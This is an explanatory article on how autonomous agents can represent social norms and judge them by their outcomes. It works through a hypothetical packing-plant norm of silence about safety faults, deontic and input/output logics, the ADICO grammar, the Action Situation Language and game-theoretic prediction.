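# Normative reasoning in autonomous agents: judging social norms by the outcomes they produce

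## Norms, values and the question an agent has to answer

Normative reasoning is reasoning about rules for what members of a group must, may or must not do. Computer scientists study it because autonomous agents, meaning programs and robots that choose their own actions, usually act alongside people and other agents in places that have rules, such as roads, markets and hospital wards. An agent therefore needs a way to represent a rule and act on it. Judging whether the rule is good is a separate, harder problem.

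In a hypothetical packing plant with forty workers, almost nobody reports safety faults. No policy forbids reporting them, but the last person who told a supervisor about a loose machine guard ate lunch alone for a month, and everyone on the floor knows why. New workers learn the rule within weeks. Most people obey it, though many of them dislike it, and occasionally an unrepaired machine injures somebody.

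A robot that moves pallets in the plant and can detect a loose guard could ask three questions about this norm. The first is what the norm requires, which is keeping quiet about faults. The second is what happens when forty people follow it. This is a question about cause and effect, and in this plant the faults don't get fixed. The third is whether that outcome is good. The robot can't answer this by watching the workers, because the answer depends on a standard it has to get from elsewhere. A robot that knew only what the norm requires would keep quiet about faults as the workers do, and so would help to injure people.

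### Norms with and without an author

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a narrower definition intended for machines. It defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because people don't demand it of anyone. The silence in the packing plant meets both conditions.

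The context C strongly affects which norms apply. Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. They describe this as initial research and give little detail, so the exact figure deserves caution. Still, the result suggests that a short list of universal rules would cover few of the norms an agent needs.

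The plant's norm of silence is a convention, a norm that spreads through a population by imitation and mutual expectation without anyone deciding on it or writing it down. A prescription is a norm that someone lays down explicitly as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, usually with some means of enforcement. In the doctoral thesis *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes (2023) points out that a computer system holds conventions in the agents' own data, so an outsider has to infer them from what the agents do, while prescriptions are usually held in a separate data structure that the agents can read and reason about. Montes then uses "norm" only for prescriptions, which is convenient for engineering. The wider sense, which covers both, is more useful for judging how a group lives because it includes conventions like the plant's silence, which shapes behaviour there far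 more than anything on the noticeboard.

Suppose management responds with a written rule: a worker who notices a fault in a machine must report it before the end of the shift. The rule has three parts. Its condition fixes when and to whom it applies (a worker has noticed a fault). Its modality, which logicians call "deontic", is obligation, rather than prohibition or permission. Its target is the act of reporting. A target can also be a state of affairs, as in "the guard must be in place whenever the belt is running". Formal languages for norms encode these parts in very different ways, but the same parts recur across them.

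There are two ways to enforce a prescription, regimentation and sanctions. Regimentation makes the violation impossible. For example, a press that will not start while its guard is open regiments the rule about guards. A sanction is a penalty for a detected violation or a reward for compliance. Management cannot regiment the duty to report, since no machine can make a person speak up, so it has to use a fine for silence or a bonus for each report. Somebody then has to detect the silence and collect the fine. Montes notes that a sanction usually creates a new obligation for the enforcer, although some models avoid this by having the software platform punish automatically.

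Conventions have sanctions too. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) gives employment as the standard case. The contract regulates it formally, but reputation, gossip and blacklisting usually have more influence. So a worker who spots a loose machine guard may be fined by management if she keeps quiet and shunned by her coworkers at lunch for a month if she speaks up. Which penalty has more influence depends on the people in the plant and cannot be determined from the text of the rule.

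### Social norms and moral norms

The philosopher Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral norms by people's reasons for following them. Whether people follow a social norm depends on what others do and expect, while their commitment to a moral norm tends not to. Her test is whether "others did it" works as an excuse. Someone who has not paid their dues can reasonably say that nobody pays, but a soldier who has killed prisoners cannot justify it by saying that his fellow soldiers did the same.

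She had set out the formal version earlier, in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. Let R be a rule for a certain type of situation, one where people's interests partly conflict. R is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows that R exists and applies, and prefers to conform to it on condition that two expectations hold:

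- the empirical expectation that enough other people conform to R in such situations;
- the normative expectation that enough other people expect one to conform, which for some followers must include the belief that those people may reward or punish.

The preference disappears if either expectation does. On this definition, a social norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference, even if no one is currently following it. People follow the norm only if they also believe that the conditions hold.

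Back in the plant, consider a worker who would happily report faults if her colleagues did. She sees them keep quiet and expects them to shun her if she doesn't, so she keeps quiet as well. For her the silence is a social norm. Another worker reports every fault regardless, because someone could lose a hand, and he follows a moral norm that happens to clash with the social one. (Bicchieri uses "convention" more narrowly than computer scientists do, for rules such as driving on the right, where each person's interest and the group's interest coincide. The silence would not count, since a worker with her hands near the loose guard has a selfish reason to break it.)

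The two expectations also explain how a norm can persist after most people have stopped supporting it. *The Rules We Live By* uses the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but see everyone else wearing one. Each may assume that the others wear it out of sincere religious conviction, and conclude that she alone is the deviant. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Similarly, thirty of the forty workers might privately want faults reported, each believing that almost no one else does. A frank meeting could then end the norm in an afternoon, but it would not change a norm that people held unconditionally. An agent that has to forecast behaviour therefore needs to know whether people hold a norm conditionally or unconditionally.

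The distinction is less sharp than the definition suggests. Bicchieri offers the conditions as a rational reconstruction, and she thinks people mostly follow norms automatically. She also concedes in a footnote that commitment to a moral norm can give way where violence is a daily occurrence, citing the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. Hume thought that our moral obligation to follow the rules of justice depends on others following them too. Bicchieri answers that rules which depend on others in this way, including those of fairness, are social norms. Anyone who thinks fairness binds us regardless of what others do will disagree.

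"Moral" here describes the follower's attitude. A person can hold a terrible rule unconditionally, and a social norm such as reciprocity can do a great deal of good. Bicchieri's test helps to predict who will comply with a norm, but it is not meant to judge whether the norm is good.

The survival of a norm is weak evidence of its merit, so an agent has to look at what the norm actually does. A respectable tradition holds that norms last because they are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the economist George Akerlof's analysis of sharecropping as an example: a tenant who keeps a share of the crop works harder than a labourer on a fixed wage, so the arrangement produces more, and its efficiency explains the norm. But the same reasoning can justify any norm after the fact, and norms that discriminate against women and minorities have lasted as well.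 Corruption does huge harm, yet the entry, citing later work by Bicchieri, notes that this harm has not been enough to bring about an overhaul even in societies on the brink of collapse.

### From a value to a goal

To judge a norm's effects, the agent needs a value, which is a general standard, such as equality or security, for assessing states of affairs and behaviour. Values are broader than norms. Security matters nearly everywhere, while the norm "Report faults before the end of the shift" applies in one plant.

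Much of the work on agents takes its account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In the 1992 text that Montes quotes, Schwartz describes values as concepts or beliefs about desirable end states or behaviours. They transcend specific situations, guide how people select or evaluate behaviour and events, and are ranked by importance. Schwartz adds that the main content of a value is the type of goal it expresses, and that these goals serve three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. He also identifies ten broad types of value that recur across the world's major cultures, including security, universalism, conformity, tradition and power.

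Moral philosophy has discussed values for much longer than psychology has, but Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a short paper with the same title as the thesis, that definitions in terms of right and wrong are hard to turn into anything a program can compute. Schwartz's link between values and goals gives a programmer something to encode. However, Schwartz describes what people do value, not what they should, and his list includes power and conformity. Judging by conformity alone might favour the silence in the plant. Montes and colleagues explicitly leave open where an agent's values should come from.

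How a value becomes a goal depends on context. Montes and colleagues use gender equality as their example. At work it becomes equal recognition for equal work, in pay and promotion, and at home it becomes an even division of domestic tasks. Where wealth is at stake, as in tax policy, equality might become a low Gini index, a number that runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. Montes and colleagues want such goals to be matters of degree, with a threshold that reflects how much the agent cares about the value. The more an agent cares about equality, the lower the Gini index at which it will act.

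This step, which researchers call grounding, is easy to get wrong. Security in the packing plant could be defined as "few injuries" or "few unrepaired faults", and both seem sensible. But a busy manager might well choose "few entries in the fault log", and the norm of silence would score very well on that measure.

### The chain from norm to judgement

An agent can judge a norm by its outcome, the state that the group ends up in. The norm changes how the members of the group behave, and over time their behaviour leads to the outcome. The agent then judges the outcome against a value that it holds as a concrete goal.

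Philosophers and economists have long reasoned this way about laws. Montes and colleagues stated the chain as a programme for artificial agents. In their account, norms work through rewards and punishments, which make some changes in the environment more likely than others. A norm is aligned with a value when putting it into force leads to an outcome that scores highly on that value's goal. "A norm is not moral in itself," they write, a claim that defenders of duty-based ethics reject. They object that earlier work used values as labels that a programmer attaches to particular actions or options. An agent with a "safe" label on the act of reporting cannot tell that a reporting rule protects nobody if everyone ignores it.

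The effect of a written duty to report depends on how many faults workers actually report, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the plant's workers notice ten faults a month, that mechanics repair every reported fault at once, and that each unreported fault has a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone. Under the norm of silence, workers report one fault in ten, which leaves 9 × 12 = 108 unreported faults a year and 108 / 50 = 2.16 expected injuries. Management then introduces its written duty to report. If everyone complies, expected injuries fall to zero. If the shunning continues and workers report only three faults in ten, 84 unreported faults a year remain, and expected injuries fall only to 1.68.

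The rule and the value are worded the same in both cases. The difference between a cure and a modest improvement comes entirely from the behaviour in the middle of the chain, meaning who complies and who enforces which norm against whom. An agent that assumed full compliance would badly misjudge the rule even if it did every other step correctly.

Montes and colleagues present their paper as a "blue sky" proposal, and it reports no experiment. A year later, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) wrote in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, and they proposed one, also built on social psychology. The chain therefore began as a research agenda, and the evidence for it has to come from work on the separate links.

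### Who runs the chain

The obvious candidate is a designer, working before the system goes into use. In value-sensitive design, an established approach, people write the norms by hand with values in mind. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It expresses human values as normative goals and turns these into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, which software can check for conflicts while the system is still being designed. The paper demonstrates this on a network of medical body sensors. This lets people argue about a conflict before it affects a patient. But a designer has to guess how the system's users will behave, and in the packing plant a designer who had read only the official rules would have guessed wrong.

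An agent could also work through the chain itself while it acts. The pallet robot detects the loose guard, knows the local norm, and has to decide whether to raise the alarm. Many existing agents could not consider that question. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes in a footnote that work on normative agents often treats norms as something to comply with at all times, while work on ethical agents may accept a compromise between objectives. Montes and colleagues want agents that understand a norm's effects well enough to decide, on occasion, to break it.

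The community could also judge norms by their outcomes when it chooses its rules, which is the use that Montes and colleagues care about most. They would have the agents themselves propose norms, estimate the outcomes, and settle on a set through voting, argument or negotiation. The human designer supplies the values and the goals that give them meaning. The designer may give different agents different goals for the same value, so the group can agree on norms that conflict with some members' values. An undated and anonymous position paper, also called *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, gives the practical reason for this approach. If the designers later change what a value means, or how it ranks against the others, the agents can revise their own norms without anyone rewriting the rules by hand. The same paper argues that such agents would still lack moral agency, because a human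 team decides which values they have and what those values mean. That seems too quick as a reassurance, since agents could still choose harmful norms when a team fully controls what a value means. For example, if the team defined security as "few entries in the fault log", the agents could vote for a norm against reporting faults.

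## Ways of writing a norm down for a machine

A program needs a norm, such as the plant's duty to report faults, in a form it can compute with. Researchers have proposed many such forms, which differ mainly in what they let an agent do. Some only let it detect violations by comparing what people did with what they should have done. Others also help it predict behaviour, because they record what each person can do, what follows from each action and how likely a penalty is. An agent that judges norms by their outcomes has to predict behaviour, since the effect of the duty to report depends on how the plant's workers respond to it.

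### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Its textbook version, standard deontic logic, adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. The formula Op reads "it ought to be the case that p". Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory (O¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden. Logicians usually explain the operator with possible worlds: some worlds are ideal from the standpoint of ours, and Op is true if p holds in all of them. Two axioms matter here:

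- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case too.
- Axiom D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

This is enough to detect a simple violation. If r stands for "the worker reports the fault", an agent that holds both Or and ¬r can infer that the worker has broken the rule.

Problems arise with duties that come from a violation, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library borrower who ought to return books on time and must pay a fine if they are late. Many sanctions have this form, so a logic that fails on contrary-to-duty obligations also fails on much of enforcement.

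Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that writing such duties down in the obvious way leads to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his four sentences. Let g stand for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. Og. Jones ought to go.
2. O(g → t). It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
3. ¬g → O¬t. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.
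4. ¬g. He doesn't go.

Together these describe an ordinary lapse, and nobody would call them inconsistent. In standard deontic logic, however, the derivation continues:

5. Og → Ot, from 2 by axiom K.
6. Ot, from 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4.
8. Ot ∧ O¬t, from 6 and 7, which contradicts axiom D.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so once Jones stayed at home, an agent that reasoned this way could derive any obligation at all.

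The quick repairs all fail, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a similar case about a broken promise. Rewriting sentence 2 as g → Ot removes the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from ¬g alone, because a conditional with a false first half is true. Rewriting sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) makes it follow from Og. Either way, one of Chisholm's four sentences becomes redundant, though each clearly adds something. Dropping axiom D doesn't help much, because Ot and O¬t still clash, and in every logic of this family one such clash makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. In the promise case, the logic also yields the odd duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

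The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to two ways of getting an unconditional duty out of a conditional one. Both start from the premise that q is obligatory given p. Factual detachment adds that p is true, deontic detachment adds only that p is obligatory, and each concludes that q is obligatory. Step 6 uses deontic detachment and step 7 uses factual detachment, and a logic that allows both without restriction produces the clash.

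Giving up either kind of detachment causes problems. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. With unrestricted factual detachment, the fact that Doe will kill her is enough to give him a duty to do it gently, although he could still leave her alone. With deontic detachment only, we can't use conditional duties to work out what someone should do after violating a duty, which is when people need them. A common compromise allows factual detachment only once p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more.

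### Input/output logic

One repair has led to working software. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) observe that people can obey or break a norm, but the norm is neither true nor false. They therefore keep norms out of the logical formulas and write each one as a pair (a, x), read as "in situation a, x ought to be the case". A set N of such pairs turns a description A of the situation into a set of obligations.

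The simplest version of the operation is

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))),

where Cn stands for all the logical consequences of a set of statements. Suppose the pallet robot's only norm is (fault noticed, report), and its facts are "a fault was noticed and it is Tuesday". It first draws the consequences of the facts, which include "a fault was noticed". It then finds the pairs whose first half is among those consequences and collects their second halves, here "report". Finally it draws the consequences of what it has collected. Stronger versions add reasoning by cases, or feed obligations back in as if they were facts, so that one duty can trigger another.

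In input/output logic, facts do not automatically pass into the output, so a violation need not cause a contradiction. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) illustrates this with an unconditional norm against killing and a situation in which someone has killed. The output contains "no killing" and the separate set of facts contains "killing". An agent detects the violation by comparing the two sets.

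Chisholm's case still produces a contradiction in the versions that feed obligations back in as input. Steen writes the norms as (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, h is helping and t is telling. The input is ¬h. The first norm yields h, which is added to the input alongside ¬h. Both conditional norms then apply, so the output contains both t and ¬t.

In *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), Makinson and van der Torre had already proposed solving this by using only as many of the norms as the facts allow. The agent looks for the largest subsets of N whose output is consistent with what has happened. Here it must drop (⊤, h), because that norm always yields h and Jones hasn't helped. It can keep the other two, of which only (¬h, ¬t) applies, so Jones ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. The method treats the input as settled. *Defeasible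 Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) connects this choice to Hansson's work of 1969 and to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Since what has happened cannot be undone, no current duty can require it to be otherwise.

As Steen notes, the duty to help then disappears from the output, although it is in principle still in force. So an agent needs two computations. It can use the simplest unconstrained operation to work out what Jones has done wrong, and a constrained one to work out what he should do now.

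The wording of the norms can change the result. In an example that Makinson and van der Torre discuss, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog it must have both a fence and a warning sign. The cottage has a dog, so the agent drops the norm against fences and dogs and concludes that the cottage needs a fence and a sign. If that norm is split into "no fence" and "no dog", without changing its meaning, there are two largest consistent subsets of the norms. One requires no fence, and the other requires a fence and a sign. A cautious agent, which accepts only what follows from both subsets, no longer has a duty to put up a fence or a sign. An agent that accepts everything from either subset gets contradictory duties about the fence. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this sensitivity is a virtue or a vice. It looks like a vice for a machine that reads rules drafted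 by busy people, because the way they happened to divide up a rule would affect what the machine does.

There has been more progress on computation than on this problem. Steen's program, rio, breaks the task into a series of satisfiability problems, a standard type of logic problem for which fast solvers exist. It can produce a finite description of every obligation in force, whereas earlier procedures checked one proposed obligation at a time. This helps an agent in an unfamiliar situation, which might not think to check the obligation that matters. One application is legal texts, and a knowledge base named DAPRECO already encodes much of the European Union's data protection regulation in a variant of this logic.

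In the plant, such a program could derive the duty to report and detect that a worker had kept quiet. It could not predict the silence, because a pair (a, x) does not represent what the workers want, what else they could do or how their colleagues will treat them.

### Rules that create facts

The norms discussed so far are regulative, meaning they require, forbid or allow something. A constitutive norm instead creates a status or a kind of fact. The philosopher John Searle gave the usual form, "X counts as Y in context C." For example, a piece of printed paper counts as money, and a ball over the line counts as a goal.

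Regulative norms often depend on constitutive ones. In the plant, management might decide that a guard that moves more than 5 millimetres counts as a fault, and that a message to the shift supervisor counts as a report. Neither decision obliges anyone to do anything. The robot's sensor measures movement in millimetres, so without the first decision a reading of 7 would not trigger the duty to report.

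These definitions also affect outcomes. If management raised the limit to 10 millimetres, the number of faults and violations would fall, but the machines would be just as dangerous. An agent that looked only at the obligations would miss the change, because the duty to report would be worded the same.

### Social laws: deleting actions

In the 1990s the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz represented norms much more simply, as social laws. A social law is a set of restrictions, each naming an action and the circumstances in which no agent may take it. For example, a law for warehouse robots might forbid driving north in every southbound lane. The designer then checks that each robot can still reach its destinations with the actions it has left.

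Social laws make behaviour easier to predict because the calculation can leave out forbidden actions. However, the model assumes compliance, so it contains no violations and sanctions have no role in it. The rule about presses and open guards works well as a social law because a machine can regiment it, but the duty to report does not.

Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, makes a related objection to agents built always to comply with norms. She argues that they are too rigid for what she calls open societies, where independently designed agents with different interests meet, norms change often, and one agent's compliance can damage another's goals. She wants agents to decide whether to comply based on their own goals, which makes them more useful but much harder to predict.

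### ADICO: a grammar for institutions

Social scientists needed a way to record rules that people sometimes break. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a grammar that divides a rule into five fields, whose initials spell ADICO. The plant's written duty fits it well if we add a fine of 50 euros:

| Field | What it records | The duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (A) | whom the rule applies to | workers in the plant |
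| Deontic (D) | must, may or must not | must |
| Aim (I) | the action or outcome concerned | report the fault before the end of the shift |
| Condition (C) | when the rule applies | when the worker has noticed a fault in a machine |
| Or else (O) | what follows from non-compliance | pay a fine of 50 euros |

Some statements leave fields empty. As Montes and colleagues summarize it, a strategy fills only AIC ("workers report faults when they notice them"), a convention fills ADIC, and a rule fills all five.

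The plant's norm of silence fits this scheme badly. It is a convention, so it should take the form ADIC, which has no field for the penalty of a month of lunches alone. An agent that stored the norm without the penalty would lose the fact that best explains why people obey it. Even if the penalty were added in the "or else" field, the grammar has no field for how likely it is.

ADICO helps researchers compare and classify rules, but it was not designed for machines to read. In early work, researchers based formal games on ADICO statements, but Montes and colleagues point out that nobody tried to automate that step. Others have used ADICO in computer simulations of shared resources such as fisheries and forests, though only with strategies and conventions assembled from fixed lists of options.

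### Norms as numbers

A designer who wants to compare many versions of a norm can write it as a fixed formula with adjustable numbers. For the duty to report, these might be the size of the fine and the probability that management detects a failure to report. A computer can then try thousands of combinations and keep the one that leads to the fewest injuries. The thesis by Montes begins with a model of taxation written this way.

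The method turns the choice of a norm into a search, which computers do well. But the search only covers norms that fit the designer's formula. If the formula contains a fine and no bonus, the search can't show that workers respond better to a bonus. It also can't produce a norm that makes reports anonymous, since that would change what a worker can do and not just the penalty for doing it.

### The Action Situation Language

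Montes and colleagues designed the Action Situation Language in 2022 to let agents consider new rules as well as new numbers. It builds on Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions, in which the physical setting, the community and the rules together shape an interaction. A description in the language accordingly has separate parts for the people, the state of the world and the rules. Every rule has the same form:

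```
rule(Id, Type, Priority,
  if Condition then Consequence where Constraints).
```

The identifier names the situation the rule belongs to. The "where" part lists further facts that must hold for the rule to apply. There are four types of rule:

| Type | What it determines | Example in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | who takes part | everyone on the shift takes part |
| Position | which roles they have | a participant with a certificate is a mechanic |
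| Choice | which actions a role allows | a worker can report a fault or keep quiet |
| Control | what follows from actions, and how likely it is | a reported fault gets repaired |

Position rules do some constitutive work here, since they decide who counts as a mechanic.

Priorities separate the world as it is from the regulations that someone might add to it. Default rules have priority 0 and describe the unregulated situation. Regulations have higher numbers, and the sign ~ before a consequence cancels the same consequence of a lower-priority rule. The rule about guards and presses, for example, needs one default and one regulation:

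```
rule(plant, choice, 0,
  if role(W, operator) then can(W, start_press) where []).

rule(plant, choice, 1,
  if role(W, operator) then ~can(W, start_press)
  where [guard_open]).
```

If the guard is open, both rules apply. The interpreter processes the higher-priority rule first and records that the operator cannot start the press. It then skips the default, which the stronger rule has cancelled. When the guard is closed, only the default applies, so the operator can start the press. Preventing the action in this way is regimentation, and it has the same effect as one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws.

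A sanction needs a control rule, because the forbidden action stays possible and only its consequences change. The language treats an obligation to do one thing as a prohibition on doing anything else. If a worker who has noticed a fault can only report it or keep quiet, the duty to report becomes a prohibition on keeping quiet. Suppose management detects a silence with probability P = 0.2 and fines the worker 50 euros:

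```
rule(plant, control, 0,
  if does(W, keep_quiet)
  then [fault_open withProb 1]
  where [noticed_fault(W)]).

rule(plant, control, 1,
  if does(W, keep_quiet)
  then [payoff(W, Y) withProb 0.2, payoff(W, X) withProb 0.8]
  where [noticed_fault(W), payoff(W, X), {Y = X - 50}]).
```

Here X is the worker's pay before the decision and Y is the pay after a fine. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × 50 = 10 euros. A worker who weighs only the fine against the shunning, and would pay more than 10 euros to avoid a month of being shunned, will keep quiet. This comparison is impossible in deontic logic, where the rule would be O(report).

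The default still applies alongside the regulation in this case. A higher-priority control rule displaces a lower one only if their consequences are incompatible, and a fault can stay open whether or not anyone pays a fine. So the fault is certain to stay open, and there is a fine in one case out of five.

This detail is easy to get wrong. In Montes and colleagues' worked example of such a prohibition, the writer declares the punishment incompatible with the action's ordinary effects, so the punishment replaces them. If that pattern were copied unchanged into the plant, the fault would stay open with a probability of only 0.8, even though fining a worker does not repair the machine. An agent would then overestimate how much good the rule does.

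Because the regulations sit on top of the defaults, an agent can run the same description with and without them. It sets a threshold, and the interpreter ignores every rule with a higher priority. At threshold 0 the description includes the plant but no fine, and threshold 1 adds the fine. The software then turns each version into a game, which the agent can analyse to compare their outcomes. The Game Description Language, an older language built for programs that play games such as chess, has no way to resolve conflicts between rules, so it suits fixed games better than changing regulations.

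Of the representations compared here, the Action Situation Language comes closest to what an agent needs to predict behaviour. A description lists the actions people could take and what would follow. By design, it doesn't specify how people choose, so the agent needs a model of their decisions before it can predict anything. Whoever writes the description must also find a value for the detection probability, P. If that value were wrong, the agent could make a precise forecast and still predict the wrong behaviour.

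Some of the things that sustain the norm of silence are also hard to express in the language. Its first version does not let the writer specify what each participant knows, which makes it hard to model thirty workers who each wrongly believe that the others oppose reporting. Shunning is easier to add, because a control rule could state that a worker who reports a fault faces shunning with probability 0.9. But this treats the other workers' behavior as a fixed part of the environment. If a new regulation might change whether they shun people, the description needs a choice rule that gives them the option.

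### From text to norms

Most real norms exist only in documents, conversations and habits, so someone has to write them down as rules for a machine. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, offer a way to turn ordinary language into norms that an agent can use. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) proposes agents that use such models to discover a society's norms, recognise violations and choose actions that comply.

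The paper's main example is a robot looking after a child under three who asks for a large pair of scissors. The robot has some general norms and uses its language model to check whether fetching the scissors would break any of them. The model's output lists two violations and a suggestion to ask the child's mother whether safety scissors would be all right. The robot then stores the specific norms it has learnt so that it needn't check again. The example is only an illustration, and the paper reports no experiment. It also reviews earlier systems such as Delphi, which labelled a one-sentence description of an action with verdicts like "rude" or "expected" but ignored the surrounding context. The review predates today's much stronger models, so it is a poor guide to what they can do.

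*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) presents a symbolic system for extracting norms from text. It turns a sentence such as "You should not eat in the library" into a structured norm by finding its deontic operator, the behaviour and the context. Olson tested it on only 105 sentences, and sentences of this kind are much simpler than a contract, where the exception to a duty may be ten pages away from the duty.

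Olson's system also has to handle people who contradict themselves, such as someone who forbids eating in the library and later allows fruit there. Olson distinguishes conflicts over the same behaviour, conflicts in which one behaviour includes the other (as eating includes eating fruit), and conflicts between behaviours that partly overlap. A defeasible calculus, a set of inference rules whose conclusions can be overturned by later information, determines which statement prevails. For some pairs of statements, the result depends on which one the speaker made first.

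An agent that extracts norms correctly can still learn bad ones. A system that listened to the plant's workers for a week might accurately learn that one must not report faults. Olson therefore adds a moral reasoner that checks norms before the agent adopts them, and he tests the system with 34 questions about moral norms and 75 about conventional ones. How well this check protects the agent depends on the moral principles that its designer supplies.

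A set of extracted norms must also be consistent. The requirements language that Silva Junior and colleagues use for their medical sensors has rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional exceptions ("unless") and deadlines ("within"). Software checks for rules that nobody can follow without breaking another, and for rules that conflict only in particular situations. For example, when a high-risk patient asks the system to stop monitoring vital signs and asks for privacy, one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the notification.

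Silva Junior and colleagues generate these rules from their goal models with fixed templates, but a language model could draft rules in the same format from a hospital's policy documents, and the software could then check them. The check would catch contradictions but not an omitted "unless", since the remaining rules could be consistent and still misstate the policy. A person would have to compare the rules with the original text.

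Deontic inference is harder to test than extraction, because an examiner needs to know the right answers. A program such as rio could supply them. The examiner would describe Chisholm's case in ordinary words, ask a language model what Jones should do now, and compare its answer with the program's. The examiner could also reword the case and check that the model's answer stays the same, as it should. But rio's answers depend on which version of the logic the examiner picks, and constrained input/output logic gives different answers about the cottage when someone splits one sentence into two. A language model that gave the same answer both times would disagree with the program at least once, and most people would agree with the model.

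## Predicting what a norm will lead to

Once a norm is machine-readable, an agent can try to predict what people will do under it. The 2022 software that Montes and colleagues built around the Action Situation Language takes a written rule and predicts its likely results. It follows a framework by Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities of fishers, loggers and farmers make rules for the resources they share.

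### Ostrom's framework

Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework lists what an analyst should examine in any social interaction. Its central element is the action situation, in which participants hold positions, choose actions and jointly produce outcomes. The action situation also includes what participants know, how much control they have, and how each outcome benefits or harms them. Three outside factors shape it: the physical conditions, the rules, and the community, meaning the relevant features of the people involved, such as their age or strength.

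A fishing village cannot move the fish or quickly change its members, but it can change its rules. An analyst describes all three factors, predicts how the participants will interact, and judges the outcomes. If the outcomes are poor, the analyst tries again with different rules. Policy researchers still use the framework to study pollution, waste and conservation. It contains no procedure for predicting how participants will interact, and the 2022 model automates that step.

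### From rules to a distribution over outcomes

The software starts from a description in the Action Situation Language and proceeds as follows:

1. It applies the boundary, position and choice rules to find the participants and the actions open to them.
2. It builds a game round, in which every participant moves once without seeing the others' moves.
3. It applies the control rules to each combination of moves. Facts that the results do not contradict carry over to the next state.
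4. Each new state starts another round, until a stopping condition holds or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

This produces an extensive-form game, a tree of moves, including chance moves, that ends in outcomes. To make a prediction from it, the user still has to add a model of how participants choose and specify what each outcome is worth to them, in money or anything else they care about.

In their own examples, Montes and colleagues assume that participants play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The software finds one by backward induction. It solves the last rounds first, replaces each with the payoffs that participants can expect from it, and works back to the start. This excludes threats that a participant would have no reason to carry out. The software then multiplies the probabilities along each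 branch to get the probability of each outcome. With a formula that scores outcomes, the agent can compute the expected score of one set of rules and compare it with that of another.

### What the model predicts in its authors' examples

One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma over three rounds. In each round, two players who both cooperate earn 6 each, two who both defect earn 3 each, and a lone defector earns 9 while the other player gets nothing. Without regulation, the players defect in every round and finish with 9 each. Montes and colleagues then add a rule that makes a third consecutive defection impossible. In the new equilibrium, both players finish with 12, which is more than 9 but well below the 18 they would each earn by always cooperating.

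Working through the game tree shows that under this rule each player ends with 12 whatever the two do in the first round, as long as they play their best afterwards. Any probability of cooperating in the first round is therefore an equilibrium, and the software's result of one half is just one of infinitely many. This means we can predict the players' payoffs but not how they will behave in the first round.

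Under a second regulation, when both players defect, a coin toss gives one of them 9 and the other nothing. Montes and colleagues compare this to two countries that both keep polluting until extreme weather damages one of them. The players go back to defecting every time. Over two rounds, each player gets 9 on average, up from 6 without the regulation, but half the time one player ends with 18 and the other with nothing.

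The software also reproduces a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A participant can gain 3 by cheating, which makes each of the others lose 1. A monitor notices the cheating with probability 0.6 and can punish it, in which case the cheater loses 9 and the monitor loses 2. Punishing earns the monitor nothing, so she doesn't do it, and the participant cheats. Adding a second monitor to punish the first for negligence doesn't change this, because the second would also lose 2 by punishing and gain nothing.

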